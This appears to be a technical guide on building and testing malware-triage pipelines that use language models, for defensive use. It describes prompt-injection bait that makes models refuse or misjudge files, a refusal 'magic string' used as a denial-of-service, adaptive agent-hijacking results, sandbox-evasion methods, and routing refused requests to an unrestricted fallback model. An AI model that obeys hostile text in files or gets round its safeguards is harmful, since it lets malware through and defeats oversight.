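The best-known use of such a fallback is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after guardrails on commercial models blocked its investigation of the July 2026 break-in. According to Hugging Face, running the model on its own infrastructure also kept the attackers' data and the credentials mentioned in it inside that environment. This is useful for malware analysis too, since a suspicious document may contain a customer's confidential information.

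*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names two blocked models, both Anthropic's, so the incident doesn't show whether another company's commercial model would have answered. It also involved attack logs rather than a file written to provoke a refusal.

SC Media quotes the company's advice to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after the disclosure, explains how to set one up. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business. Talos points out that most organisations lack that expertise, so they would need to install and test a fallback in advance.

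### Who should control the guardrails?

Talos's Threat Source newsletter proposes putting guardrails in the software that runs a company's agents, so that the security team could adapt them to its own risks and temporarily lift a particular one for an authorised investigation.

The main benefit is fewer interruptions. Talos suggests a gateway that detects refusals from a commercial model and passes those requests to a smaller, unrestricted one. A company can then use the strongest commercial models for most work and still get an answer when they refuse. A more speculative proposal is for companies in one industry to fund a shared model. But the companies would have to agree on the rules, and they would all need the model at once during an attack on the whole industry.

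An attacker who plants bait in a file to make the commercial model refuse can force the gateway to use its fallback model. If the fallback is a public open model, the attacker can download it and adjust the file until the model calls it benign. The fallback can still flag malware, but its benign verdict shouldn't clear a file that another model refused.

Critics can also question whether open models are good enough. Talos's comparison of 66 combinations included only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so it provides no evidence about open ones. Choi's malware test is more encouraging, since GLM-5.2 raised few false alarms and kept flagging malware that contained inserted instructions. A smaller model that fits on a company's existing hardware might do much worse.

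Running costs are a more certain drawback. Talos says buying the necessary processors can take months and most security teams lack the specialists to operate them. Someone also has to update the fallback and check that it still works, even though it may sit idle for most of the year. For a small company, a second commercial provider and a human analyst may be a better use of the money.

The risk of misuse is harder to estimate. A dishonest employee or an intruder could use an unrestricted model to write attack code. Hostile text in a sample could also take control of an agent that has no safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates both sides of the dispute. Guardrails hindered the investigators, but Talos notes that OpenAI had removed the attacking model's guardrails for a test, which may have contributed to the attack.

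A company can reduce this risk by giving the fallback a much narrower job than a general-purpose agent has. To judge a file, the model only has to read the evidence and return a verdict, so it doesn't need internet access, passwords or permission to run programs. Logging every request would help reveal misuse by staff. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that restrictions on American models could drive customers towards Chinese ones, which gives US providers a commercial reason to improve vetted access.

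## Rules, sandboxes and analysts behind the models

A combination rule leaves some samples undecided because the models disagreed or one of them refused to answer, and conventional analysis then has to settle those cases. Rules, parsers and sandboxes don't read text for its meaning, so a weapons request or a false product description can't influence them. But they have their own blind spots, and malware authors know many of them.

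### The order of escalation

It makes sense to run the cheapest and safest checks first and leave human time for last.

| Check | What it sees despite misleading text | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and rules | Known byte patterns, imports and installation settings | The malware is new, or a small change breaks the match |
| Code parsing and deobfuscation | Hidden code and the commands it can run | A layer resists decoding |
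| Sandbox | The files, programs and servers the sample uses when it runs | The sample detects the sandbox or waits |
| Human analyst | Whether the behaviour fits the sample's supposed purpose | The analyst is tired, short of time or too trusting of a summary |

Many pipelines will have scanned the original file for signatures before calling a model. The scan is worth repeating after decoding, because encoding may have hidden a known pattern the first time.

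A solid malicious finding at any step can end the process and block the sample. If a step finds nothing, the sample should only move to the next step. To clear the sample, the pipeline needs positive evidence that it is safe, such as an exact match with a version the company has already examined and approved.

A parser would discard the comment about nuclear weapons in the UAC-0099 script and keep the command that downloads MATCHBOIL. A sandbox with internet access would record the connection to the attackers' server if the server was still running. An analyst would ask why an archive from an unexpected email contains a script that downloads another program.

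### Signals that need no model

Cohen lists three signs that gave away the Shai-Hulud file on npm without any help from a model:

- The package supposedly held only type definitions, which describe data for programming tools and contain nothing to run. Yet it had a preinstall hook, a command that npm runs automatically during installation.
- A script at the top level of the package decoded an obfuscated string and ran the result as code.
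- The package depended on Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which type definitions don't need.

The text that made some models refuse has no effect on any of these checks. However, each sign can have an innocent explanation. Legitimate packages use installation hooks, and some companies obfuscate their code to protect it from copying. The hook and the dependency were suspicious mainly because they didn't fit a package of type definitions, so the same malware would stand out less in a package that normally runs commands during installation. A pipeline might hold a package that shows one of these signs and block one that shows all three.

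### When the backstop also fails

The Mac backdoor macOS.Gaslight shows how uneven conventional checks can be. VirusTotal's antivirus engines were still missing it after a month. Apple's built-in scanner had a rule for it by early June, but SentinelLABS found that the rule matched only the file's hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, so changing a single byte would stop the rule from matching.

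A sandbox might not have helped much either. The attackers supply the access token for their Telegram channel when they start the program, and the file on VirusTotal didn't contain one. Without a token the backdoor can't receive commands, so an ordinary run would probably show little of what it can do.

Decoding the Python script in the file would have been more useful. The script collects browser data and copies the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The backdoor also gives its startup entry a name that imitates Apple's services, although the file's signature identifies no developer.

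The ALIBI experiment gives a rough idea of how often a model and an antivirus program might fail on the same file. Windows Defender missed 11 of the 50 Windows samples before the attack modified them, and the changes hid 10 of the other 39. If the first 11 stayed undetected, Defender missed 21 of the 50 modified files. Gemini 2.5 Pro called at least 30 of the same 50 benign. Choi and colleagues don't report the overlap, but in that case at least one file must have passed both checks. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about 13 files would have passed both.

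Defender, the backstop, detected none of the 40 Linux samples even before the changes, so it would not have stopped any of the 16 that Gemini later classified as benign. Defender is best known as a Windows product, and another scanner might have done far better. A company should test its backstop on each type of file it receives before relying on it.

### Malware that hides from the sandbox

MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* describes malware that looks for signs of a real user, such as mouse movements and keystrokes, and conceals its main functions if it finds none. Other malware queries the computer about its fans or temperature sensors, because virtual machines often return no result.

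Sandboxes also run each file for a limited time, and malware can evade them by waiting longer than any fixed limit, though *MLRan* (2025), a study of ransomware, reports that two minutes is enough for most freshly collected samples. Some sandboxes speed up the clock to get past the wait. MITRE notes that malware can detect this by reading the clock before and after a pause and comparing the difference with the time that should have passed.

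*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) tested four major sandboxes against a public collection of 228 evasion checks. Seventeen of the checks evaded at least one sandbox. An attacker needs only one that works, and can try the same collection. The study also presents a defensive tool that bypasses such checks over repeated runs, using rules that a language model helps to write. The tool exposed behaviour in known malware that an ordinary sandbox run had not shown.

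Malware can reveal itself by trying to evade a sandbox. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion via System Checks across Windows, Linux, macOS* (2025) recommends looking for a rapid series of queries about processors, memory and running programs. A sandbox can record those queries even if the malware then stops. Some legitimate installers also inspect the hardware, so these queries are a better reason to examine a file further than to call it malicious.

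A sandbox can therefore produce missing answers too. Choi's malware system, MARS, records whether a run succeeded, failed, timed out or lacked the necessary monitoring tools. If it has no observations, it marks them as unavailable and doesn't conclude that the behaviour is absent. A pipeline should make the same distinction. If a sample checked for a sandbox and showed no suspicious behaviour, the pipeline should treat the run as unfinished.

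Even a complete sandbox run doesn't always improve a model's verdict. Choi added sandbox results to the evidence for 14 malicious programs, seven for Windows and seven for Linux. Under the scoring method described below, the number of programs the system flagged rose from five to seven on Windows but fell from six to five on Linux. Choi kept no reproducible rule for selecting the programs, so the test is weak evidence about malware in general.

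### Scoring a model's claims by fixed rules

MARS, which Choi published in October 2026, tries to combine a model's reading of a file with the predictability of fixed rules. The model doesn't give the verdict. The process has four steps:

1. An evidence builder extracts the program's headers, imports, strings and signature details.
2. The model lists separate claims about the program, puts each in one of eleven categories and rates its severity from 1 to 5.
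3. An ordinary program multiplies each category's fixed weight by a factor for the severity and adds up the results.
4. It compares the total with two thresholds and labels the file benign, suspicious or malicious.

Suppose that GLM-5.2 finds suspicious system functions (weight 2.2) at severity 4 (factor 1.25), and a network address (weight 1.0) at severity 3 (factor 1.0):

2.2 × 1.25 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 3.75

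Choi set the thresholds separately for each model, using 197 other files. For GLM-5.2, a total below 3.025 means benign and a total of 6.05 or more means malicious. This file falls between the two, so it is classified as suspicious. If the model also recorded a false statement about the publisher as a benign sign at severity 3, that claim would have a weight of −1.5. The total would fall to 2.25, and the file would be classified as benign. Although the arithmetic is fixed, hostile text can still change the total by influencing the model's claims.

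All six models were more accurate when they gave the verdict directly, but scoring keeps the reasons for a label open to inspection. Choi could reproduce all 9,456 recorded labels exactly from the stored claims, and an analyst could see which claim had put a file over the threshold. Choi didn't test whether this helps analysts.

#### Rules without a model

Choi also ran a set of rules on the same evidence without any model. The rules flagged 50.7% of the malicious Windows programs and 24.2% of the harmless ones. On Linux, they flagged none of the 298 malicious programs but 40 of the 300 harmless ones. Only three of the pattern rules matched anything, and the collection had no rules written for Linux.

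This was a poor set of rules, and a good commercial one should do better. Its results are still a useful warning, because it failed on some of the same files as the models. None of the six models gave a usable answer for 11 of the malicious files. Ten of those were Linux programs, which the rules also missed.

A simple statistical classifier did much better. It used each file's processor type, size and randomness, and whether the file was compressed or signed. On Windows programs, it caught 93.7% of the malicious ones and correctly passed 93.6% of the harmless ones, about as well as the average model. But Choi trained it on part of the same collection, in which most programs for older 32-bit processors were malicious and most 64-bit programs were harmless, so it would probably do worse on a company's real files. It can still be a useful extra vote because it doesn't read any text.

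#### Hostile evidence

Choi altered the stored evidence for 182 files in four ways to test how manipulation affects the methods. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of malicious files flagged. The figures for scored claims and direct verdicts combine three models.

| Change to the evidence | Rules alone | Scored claims | Direct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the indicators that the rules use | −34.1 | −29.2 | −10.0 |
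| Adding harmless-looking material | 0 | +0.4 | −4.4 |
| Inserting text that resembles instructions | 0 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Adding a large amount of unrelated material | 0 | +3.7 | +3.0 |

Material meant to persuade or distract did not affect the rules. But they had flagged only 34.1% of the malicious files to begin with, and they flagged none once their indicators were gone. Removing the indicators lowered the models' detection rate less when they gave direct verdicts, presumably because they could use other clues. Harmless-looking material, however, made them miss slightly more malware. The other changes in the models' results could be due to chance, although the averages hide the large effect of inserted instructions on Gemini 2.5 Flash's scored claims.

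These results are a good argument for using rules and models together, since different changes weakened each. However, Choi edited the evidence rather than the programs, and an attacker might not be able to remove all those indicators without breaking the program.

### How much work reaches a person

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 20,000 files a day and escalates 3% of them, or 600. Rules, parsing and sandboxes settle four fifths of these. The other 120 each need a person for 20 minutes:

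20,000 × 0.03 × 0.2 × 20 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

If each analyst can spend six hours a day on this work, the company needs seven analysts. Lowering the escalation rate to 2% would save over 13 hours a day, so a team should know how many analyst hours each stricter rule adds.

Now suppose an attacker sends 1,000 more files, all with bait that makes a model refuse, and every one is escalated. If a fifth of them need a person, as before, the analysts have 320 cases in total, or 107 hours of work. If they still have only 40 hours and take cases in random order, each case has a 37.5% chance of getting attention that day. If all 1,000 baited files need a person, there are 1,120 cases and the chance falls to 11%.

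The automatic steps are easier to expand. At four minutes a run, two sandbox machines can handle 600 samples a day and five can handle 1,600.

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who flood analysts with false alarms to hide a real attack. It proposes software that periodically highlights selected alerts so that others don't distract the analyst. In its results, the risk was lowest when people deliberately ignored some alerts. *RADAMS* (2021) develops the idea with software that adapts to the analyst and the attack. Ignoring an alert is safer in a pipeline that fails closed.

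#### Grouping similar files

An attacker who needs 1,000 files quickly will probably make them from a few templates. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security describes a similar pattern in advertising fraud. Campaigns that used to involve tens of apps now involve hundreds, but the apps look mass-produced and share technical features.

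If the baited files fall into ten groups and an analyst examines two from each, the baited files add less than seven hours of work instead of 67. The pipeline should group files by their decoded code and behaviour and ignore the bait, because attackers copy bait between unrelated programs, as they did with the FRUITSHELL comment.

Finding two malicious files may justify blocking a whole group, but finding two harmless ones isn't enough to clear it. If one file in a group of 100 is malicious, an analyst who opens two at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. The pipeline should therefore clear only files whose code is identical to that of a file the analyst has examined. Holding the rest does little harm if nobody is waiting for them.

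#### Ranking and rate limits

The company could also let a model shorten the analysts' queue. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on security alerts. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. For some attacks it closed every alert, so they disappeared from the queue. This is a strong reason not to let a model close cases, even if it can help to order them.

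An attacker can manipulate the ranking too, for example by getting a model to downgrade a file to "suspicious", as ALIBI did. The ranking should therefore also use facts that text in the file can't change, such as the servers the sample contacted and the number of computers that would run it. Cases should move up as they wait, or low-ranked ones may never get attention.

A rate limit caps how many cases from one sender can enter the human queue each day. With a limit of 15, a flood from one sender would add only five hours. Files above the limit must remain on hold, because otherwise an attacker could get malware released by exceeding it. Rate limits help much less when the attacker uses many accounts or when the files come from a public package registry that the company needs, but grouping still works in those cases.

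### What the analyst should see

An analyst who reads only a model's summary may repeat its mistake. The case record should contain the raw evidence with its position in the file, the result of every conventional check, every verdict and every missing answer with its cause. An invented record might look like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature scan of the original file | Finished, no match |
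| Signature scan after decoding | Matched a rule for downloaders |
| Sandbox | Ran for two minutes and contacted an unknown server |
| Model A | No verdict, because the provider blocked the request |
| Model B | Suspicious, citing the command on line 214 |
| Model C | Benign, but it received only 60% of the file |

A summary that reported one suspicious and one benign verdict would leave out the block and the unread 40% of the file. It would also give Model C's verdict too much weight.

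*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model were easier to read and could save effort.

#### Do wrong summaries sway analysts?

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 outside security analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone, while another saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent. The agent made no errors on these emails, so Bono introduced wrong verdicts, each with a plausible explanation.

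When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts who worked alone missed 17%. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, with error rates of 54% and 48%. The analysts were therefore more easily swayed by the more dangerous kind of mistake. Part of the difference may come from the order of the emails, because the group with the agent first saw the emails it had called malicious.

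The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was true of the emails they received. Its help also raised the share of harmless emails they judged correctly from 65% to 86%. Each analyst had 19 harmless emails and one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. On average, the agent's verdicts prevented about four false alarms per analyst and caused 0.29 extra misses, or about 14 false alarms prevented for each extra miss. That could be worthwhile for ordinary phishing reports. But samples reach the escalation queue because the models disagreed or failed, so an accuracy figure from ordinary files doesn't apply to them.

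Bono concludes that analysts don't need to review emails the agent calls harmless, since they usually agree with it. Skipping these emails produced about 83% of the gain in malicious emails found per minute. For escalated malware samples, the same policy would let one model clear a file alone, which ESET advises against.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to malware analysis. They asked 24 novices and 24 experts to reverse engineer two programs, one of them with a language model's help. Novices understood almost twice as much with the model and reached the experts' level, but the experts gained little.

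Three participants reported a nonexistent security flaw that the model had suggested. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. Overall, however, the model didn't make errors more common, as ten reports written with its help contained a misunderstanding and so did ten written without it. The researchers recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may mislead people less often, or be more convincing when they do.

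In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations staff, who generally rated over-reliance on models as the most serious of five risks. One manager described how people skip a review because the model has been working well, then skip it "again and again". The interviewees also thought that less experienced analysts, who gained most from a model in the reverse engineering study, were more likely to trust one. Interviews can't show how often over-reliance happens, but the concern fits Bono's results.

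#### Judging before reading the verdict

Adding an explanation to each verdict may not solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. Model B's reference to line 214 is useful because the analyst can look at the line in seconds.

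Earlier research also found that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before they see it. An analyst could first read the raw evidence and the conventional results, write down a provisional judgement, and only then open the models' verdicts. If this step takes two minutes per case, it adds four hours to the 40 in the example. A team that can't spare the time could require the step only when a model has called the sample benign, since wrong benign verdicts were the errors Bono's analysts were most likely to follow.

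## Testing the whole pipeline

Malware can get through a pipeline even when every part passes its own test. If a model refuses to read a baited file, a test of the model alone records no mistake, because the model never called the file harmless. But if the pipeline's software then releases the file, the pipeline has failed. Testing the model alone can also make a pipeline look worse than it is, because another check may stop a file that the model refused to read.

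The test should therefore follow each sample through the whole pipeline and check whether it reached the user. Elastic similarly tests the automated workflows that models write for its security agent by running each one to completion, because some look correct but fail when they run.

### A paired test

A paired test sends the same samples through the full pipeline with and without hostile text. It needs both malicious and benign samples:

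| Sample | Without hostile text | With hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Shows how much malware the pipeline normally misses | Shows whether the text gets more malware through |
| Benign | Shows how often the pipeline normally stops harmless files | Shows how easily an attacker could cause stoppages |

The hostile text should include commands, false explanations, forbidden subjects, fake errors and filler, because a pipeline that withstands one kind may fail on another. The text has to be in the file itself, rather than in the stored evidence as in Choi's study, so that the test also covers the evidence builder.

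Adding text also makes a file larger and changes its fingerprint, which can affect conventional checks. A third version of each sample, with the same amount of neutral text, shows whether the wording or the extra material changed the result.

A model can give different verdicts on the same file. Choi later repeated 1,759 calls on malicious samples with identical evidence. In about 2% of cases, the model flagged the sample in one run but not in the other. A team should run the unmodified samples twice to see how much its own results vary. It should also run all versions during the same period, so that a provider's update can't affect only one of them.

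The final test needs samples that nobody used to adjust the pipeline. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, describes using the same data for adjustment and testing as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Accuracy can be much higher on the data used for adjustment. For Choi's scoring method, balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files) was 10.6 to 18.3 percentage points higher on the files used to set the thresholds than on the main test files.

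The test should run on an isolated copy of the pipeline. The team should clear stored verdicts between runs, because the pipeline may otherwise return a sample's earlier verdict without calling a model. The team also shouldn't upload its modified malware to public scanning services. Choi and colleagues avoided such uploads in their ALIBI experiments.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count |
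|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared | Malicious samples that the pipeline releases |
| Severity lowered | Malicious samples that hostile text moves from "blocked" to "held", or from "malicious" to a milder verdict |
| Missing answers | Calls without a usable verdict, listed by model and cause |
| Parts unread | The share of each sample that no model received |
| False alarms | Benign samples that the pipeline blocks or holds |
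| Delay | The time from a sample's arrival to the final decision |

The number of wrongly cleared samples matters most, but a pipeline could reduce it to zero by holding every file. Tests of AI agents have the same problem, because an agent that abandons every task would resist all attacks and be useless. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, deal with this by measuring how often an attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack.

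The false alarm count should include harmless files that the pipeline holds because a model didn't answer. Choi counts only "suspicious" and "malicious" verdicts as false alarms, which is reasonable for comparing models. But in a pipeline that fails closed, a refusal also delays the user's file.

The team should report the delay for the slowest 5% of files as well as the median, which may not reflect very long waits. Choi allowed 600 seconds for a request and up to three retries. If the limit applies to each attempt, a file could wait 40 minutes for one model, even though the median response took seconds.

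Results for different file types should also be kept separate. When GPT-OSS-20B gave direct verdicts in Choi's main test, it flagged 95.3% of the malicious Windows programs but only 59.4% of the Linux ones, so the combined rate of 77.4% is a poor estimate for either group.

### How counting can hide missing answers

Cloudflare left malformed replies out of some of its results. This is a sound way to compare models' judgements, but it doesn't count a type of failure that could let malware through.

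Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tests 100 malicious scripts with and without hostile text:

| Result | Without hostile text | With hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | 85 | 72 |
| "Benign" | 15 | 8 |
| Malformed reply | 0 | 20 |
| Detection rate, excluding malformed replies | 85% | 90% |
| Detection rate, counting all 100 scripts | 85% | 72% |
| Scripts released if the pipeline fails open | 15 | 28 |
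| Scripts released if the pipeline fails closed | 15 | 8 |

With the hostile text present, a pipeline that fails open would release almost twice as many malicious scripts as before. One that fails closed would release fewer but have to hold 20 scripts for another check. Excluding malformed replies would make the hostile text seem to improve detection, because 72 of the 80 usable verdicts are correct.

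*When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), a study of hostile text in scientific papers that AI models review, counts invalid replies as failed attacks and reports them separately. The attack in the example succeeds only 8% of the time by that method. Counting this way makes sense if the attacker needs a favourable review, but malware can also get through a scanner that gives no verdict.

How missing answers are counted can also change how models compare. Qwen3.5-397B, the most accurate model on Choi's usable results, was 2.9 percentage points ahead of GLM-5.2. When missing answers were counted as errors, Qwen scored 96.2% and GLM 95.8%, a lead of only 0.4 points. It's best to publish both figures, as Choi does, together with the number of missing answers.

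### What a small test can show

Two models called none of the 35 modified Windows files in the ALIBI test benign, which still allows a true error rate of about 8%. To calculate this limit, suppose that a model's true error rate is p and that its errors are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in 35 files is (1 − p)³⁵. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

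p = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8.2%

A model that wrongly cleared 8.2% of such files would still pass this test without a single error one time in 20. A two-sided 95% interval, which many statistics programs report by default, would extend to 10.0%. Larger tests can rule out lower rates:

| Samples tested with no errors | Highest compatible error rate (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
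| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits are valid only if the samples are different enough to count separately. Choi's 1,195 programs formed only 1,001 groups of near-duplicates. If 35 files came from ten groups and a model treated all the files in a group alike, the test would contain only ten independent results, and the limit would rise to about 26%. The limits also don't apply to kinds of malware or hostile text that the test left out.

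In a larger test, collecting varied samples and confirming their labels would probably take far more work than running the models. With 300 malicious and 300 benign samples in three versions each, the test would cover 1,800 files. At Choi's estimated prices, running three models once on each file would cost about $20, although large scripts would cost more.

#### Comparing results in pairs

A paired test can provide strong evidence of a change even with few samples. The ALIBI test of a warning in the system prompt is an example, with each of the 35 files counted once:

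| | Benign with the warning | Not benign with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign with the ordinary prompt | 15 | 14 |
| Not benign with the ordinary prompt | 0 | 6 |

The McNemar test looks only at the files whose result changed, because the other 21 don't favour either prompt. Here, 14 files changed for the better and none for the worse. If the warning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance that all 14 would go the same way is:

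2 × 0.5¹⁴ ≈ 0.0001

The factor of 2 is included because 14 changes for the worse would have been equally surprising. If ten files had improved and four had got worse, the result would have been 0.18, which chance could easily explain. With fewer than six changes, the result can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, even if they all go in the same direction.

The same test can compare a pipeline's decisions with and without hostile text. It shows whether there is good evidence that the text affects those decisions, but not whether the pipeline is safe. It also counts near-duplicate files as separate evidence, so a team should use only one file from each group of near-duplicates.

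### Fault tests without malware

A team can use a harmless file to test how its pipeline handles missing answers. This works better than using malware because no other check is likely to stop a harmless file. If the pipeline releases the file when it should hold it, the fault is in the software.

The following cases apply to the one-model procedure described earlier, using a file that the pipeline normally clears:

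| Simulated fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Every attempt times out | Held |
| The first attempt times out and the second returns "benign" | Clear |
| The first attempt returns a refusal and the second returns "benign" | Held |
| Every reply is empty | Held |
| Every reply breaks off after the word "benign" | Held |
| Every reply has a stop reason the software doesn't know | Held |
| The scanner crashes halfway through | Still "unchecked", and not released |

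*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, adds faults such as lost connections, rate limits, outdated data and changed response formats. A team with a panel of models should also simulate a case where two models refuse to answer and one returns a benign verdict.

The team can run these tests without calling a real model. *llmposter 0.4.6* is a mock server that imitates the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini interfaces, including each provider's refusal format. For agents, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The program can pass on a tool's response unchanged or alter it, and it records what it did. It can also repeat the same faults in a later run, so developers can check whether a fix worked.

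Some faults produce replies that look normal. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests these separately by replacing a correct tool result with one that is wrong but plausible. A malware analysis team could simulate a well-formed "benign" verdict citing a VirusTotal lookup that never ran. The pipeline should detect that the lookup is missing from its log.

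#### Refusal test strings

A mock server can't show whether the connection to the real provider works. In September 2025, Anthropic documented a string that made its API return a refusal, so that developers could test their software. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* points out that an attacker could put the same string into any text that Claude would read. If an application kept that text in the conversation, it could keep receiving refusals until someone removed the text.

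Frichette reports that the string no longer worked as of May 2026, and Anthropic no longer lists one in its instructions for handling refusals. If another provider documents such a string, a team can use it for an occasional live test, but it should first confirm that the provider returned a refusal. Once the string stops working, the harmless test file will get a benign verdict, and the test won't show how the pipeline handles refusals.

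### When to repeat the tests

A model can change while its name stays the same. Choi, for example, could select models only by general name, not by dated version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider's configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that overall scores don't show. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, therefore considers it necessary to measure a system after deployment to check that it still works as expected and to track unforeseen outputs and drift.

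Guardrails change too, so a refusal rate from a few months ago could be too high or too low.

A team can easily run fault tests after every software change. The full paired test is worth repeating whenever the team changes a model, system prompt, evidence builder or access route, and when researchers report a new kind of hostile text. Between these tests, running a small fixed set of samples can reveal changes on the provider's side. Suppose a team sends the same 200 samples each day and normally gets about ten missing answers. If the underlying rate hasn't changed and the failures are independent, 20 or more missing answers would occur by chance on fewer than 1% of days, so that result is worth investigating.

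Each test record should include the model's version where available, the provider, the settings, the prompt, and the full inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the team may see that results have changed but be unable to find out why.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set measures a pipeline's resistance only to hostile text that already exists. An attacker can study how the pipeline responds and adapt the next file, so the pipeline may do much worse in use than in the test.

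*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than the previous one, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using one group of tasks, and tried them on other tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, and the tasks involved email and files rather than malware, but the result shows that an agent can resist known attacks well and still be vulnerable to new ones.

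He and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defence, they took the attack that worked best. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that adapted to the defence. They tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because those cases were vulnerable, so some of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

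An adaptive test can fail to find a weakness because the test was poor. In *RAISED* (2026), a study of another defence, the researchers tried a program that improves its attacks by learning from the results. The program never received a useful signal to learn from, so they didn't count its failure as evidence that their defence was safe. A malware team should be equally careful if its testers find nothing in an afternoon.

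Testers who didn't build the pipeline are more likely to question its assumptions. They should target the pipeline's final decision, because an attacker doesn't care which part fails. The number of attempts also matters. A public contest that CAISI helped to analyse drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people against 13 leading models, far more than a security team could make itself.

Repeated attempts can succeed even if the attacker learns nothing from them. In CAISI's tests, the average attack success rate across five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. A malware author can likewise submit many slightly different copies of one program. The test should therefore include groups of such copies and count a group as a failure if the pipeline clears even one malicious copy.
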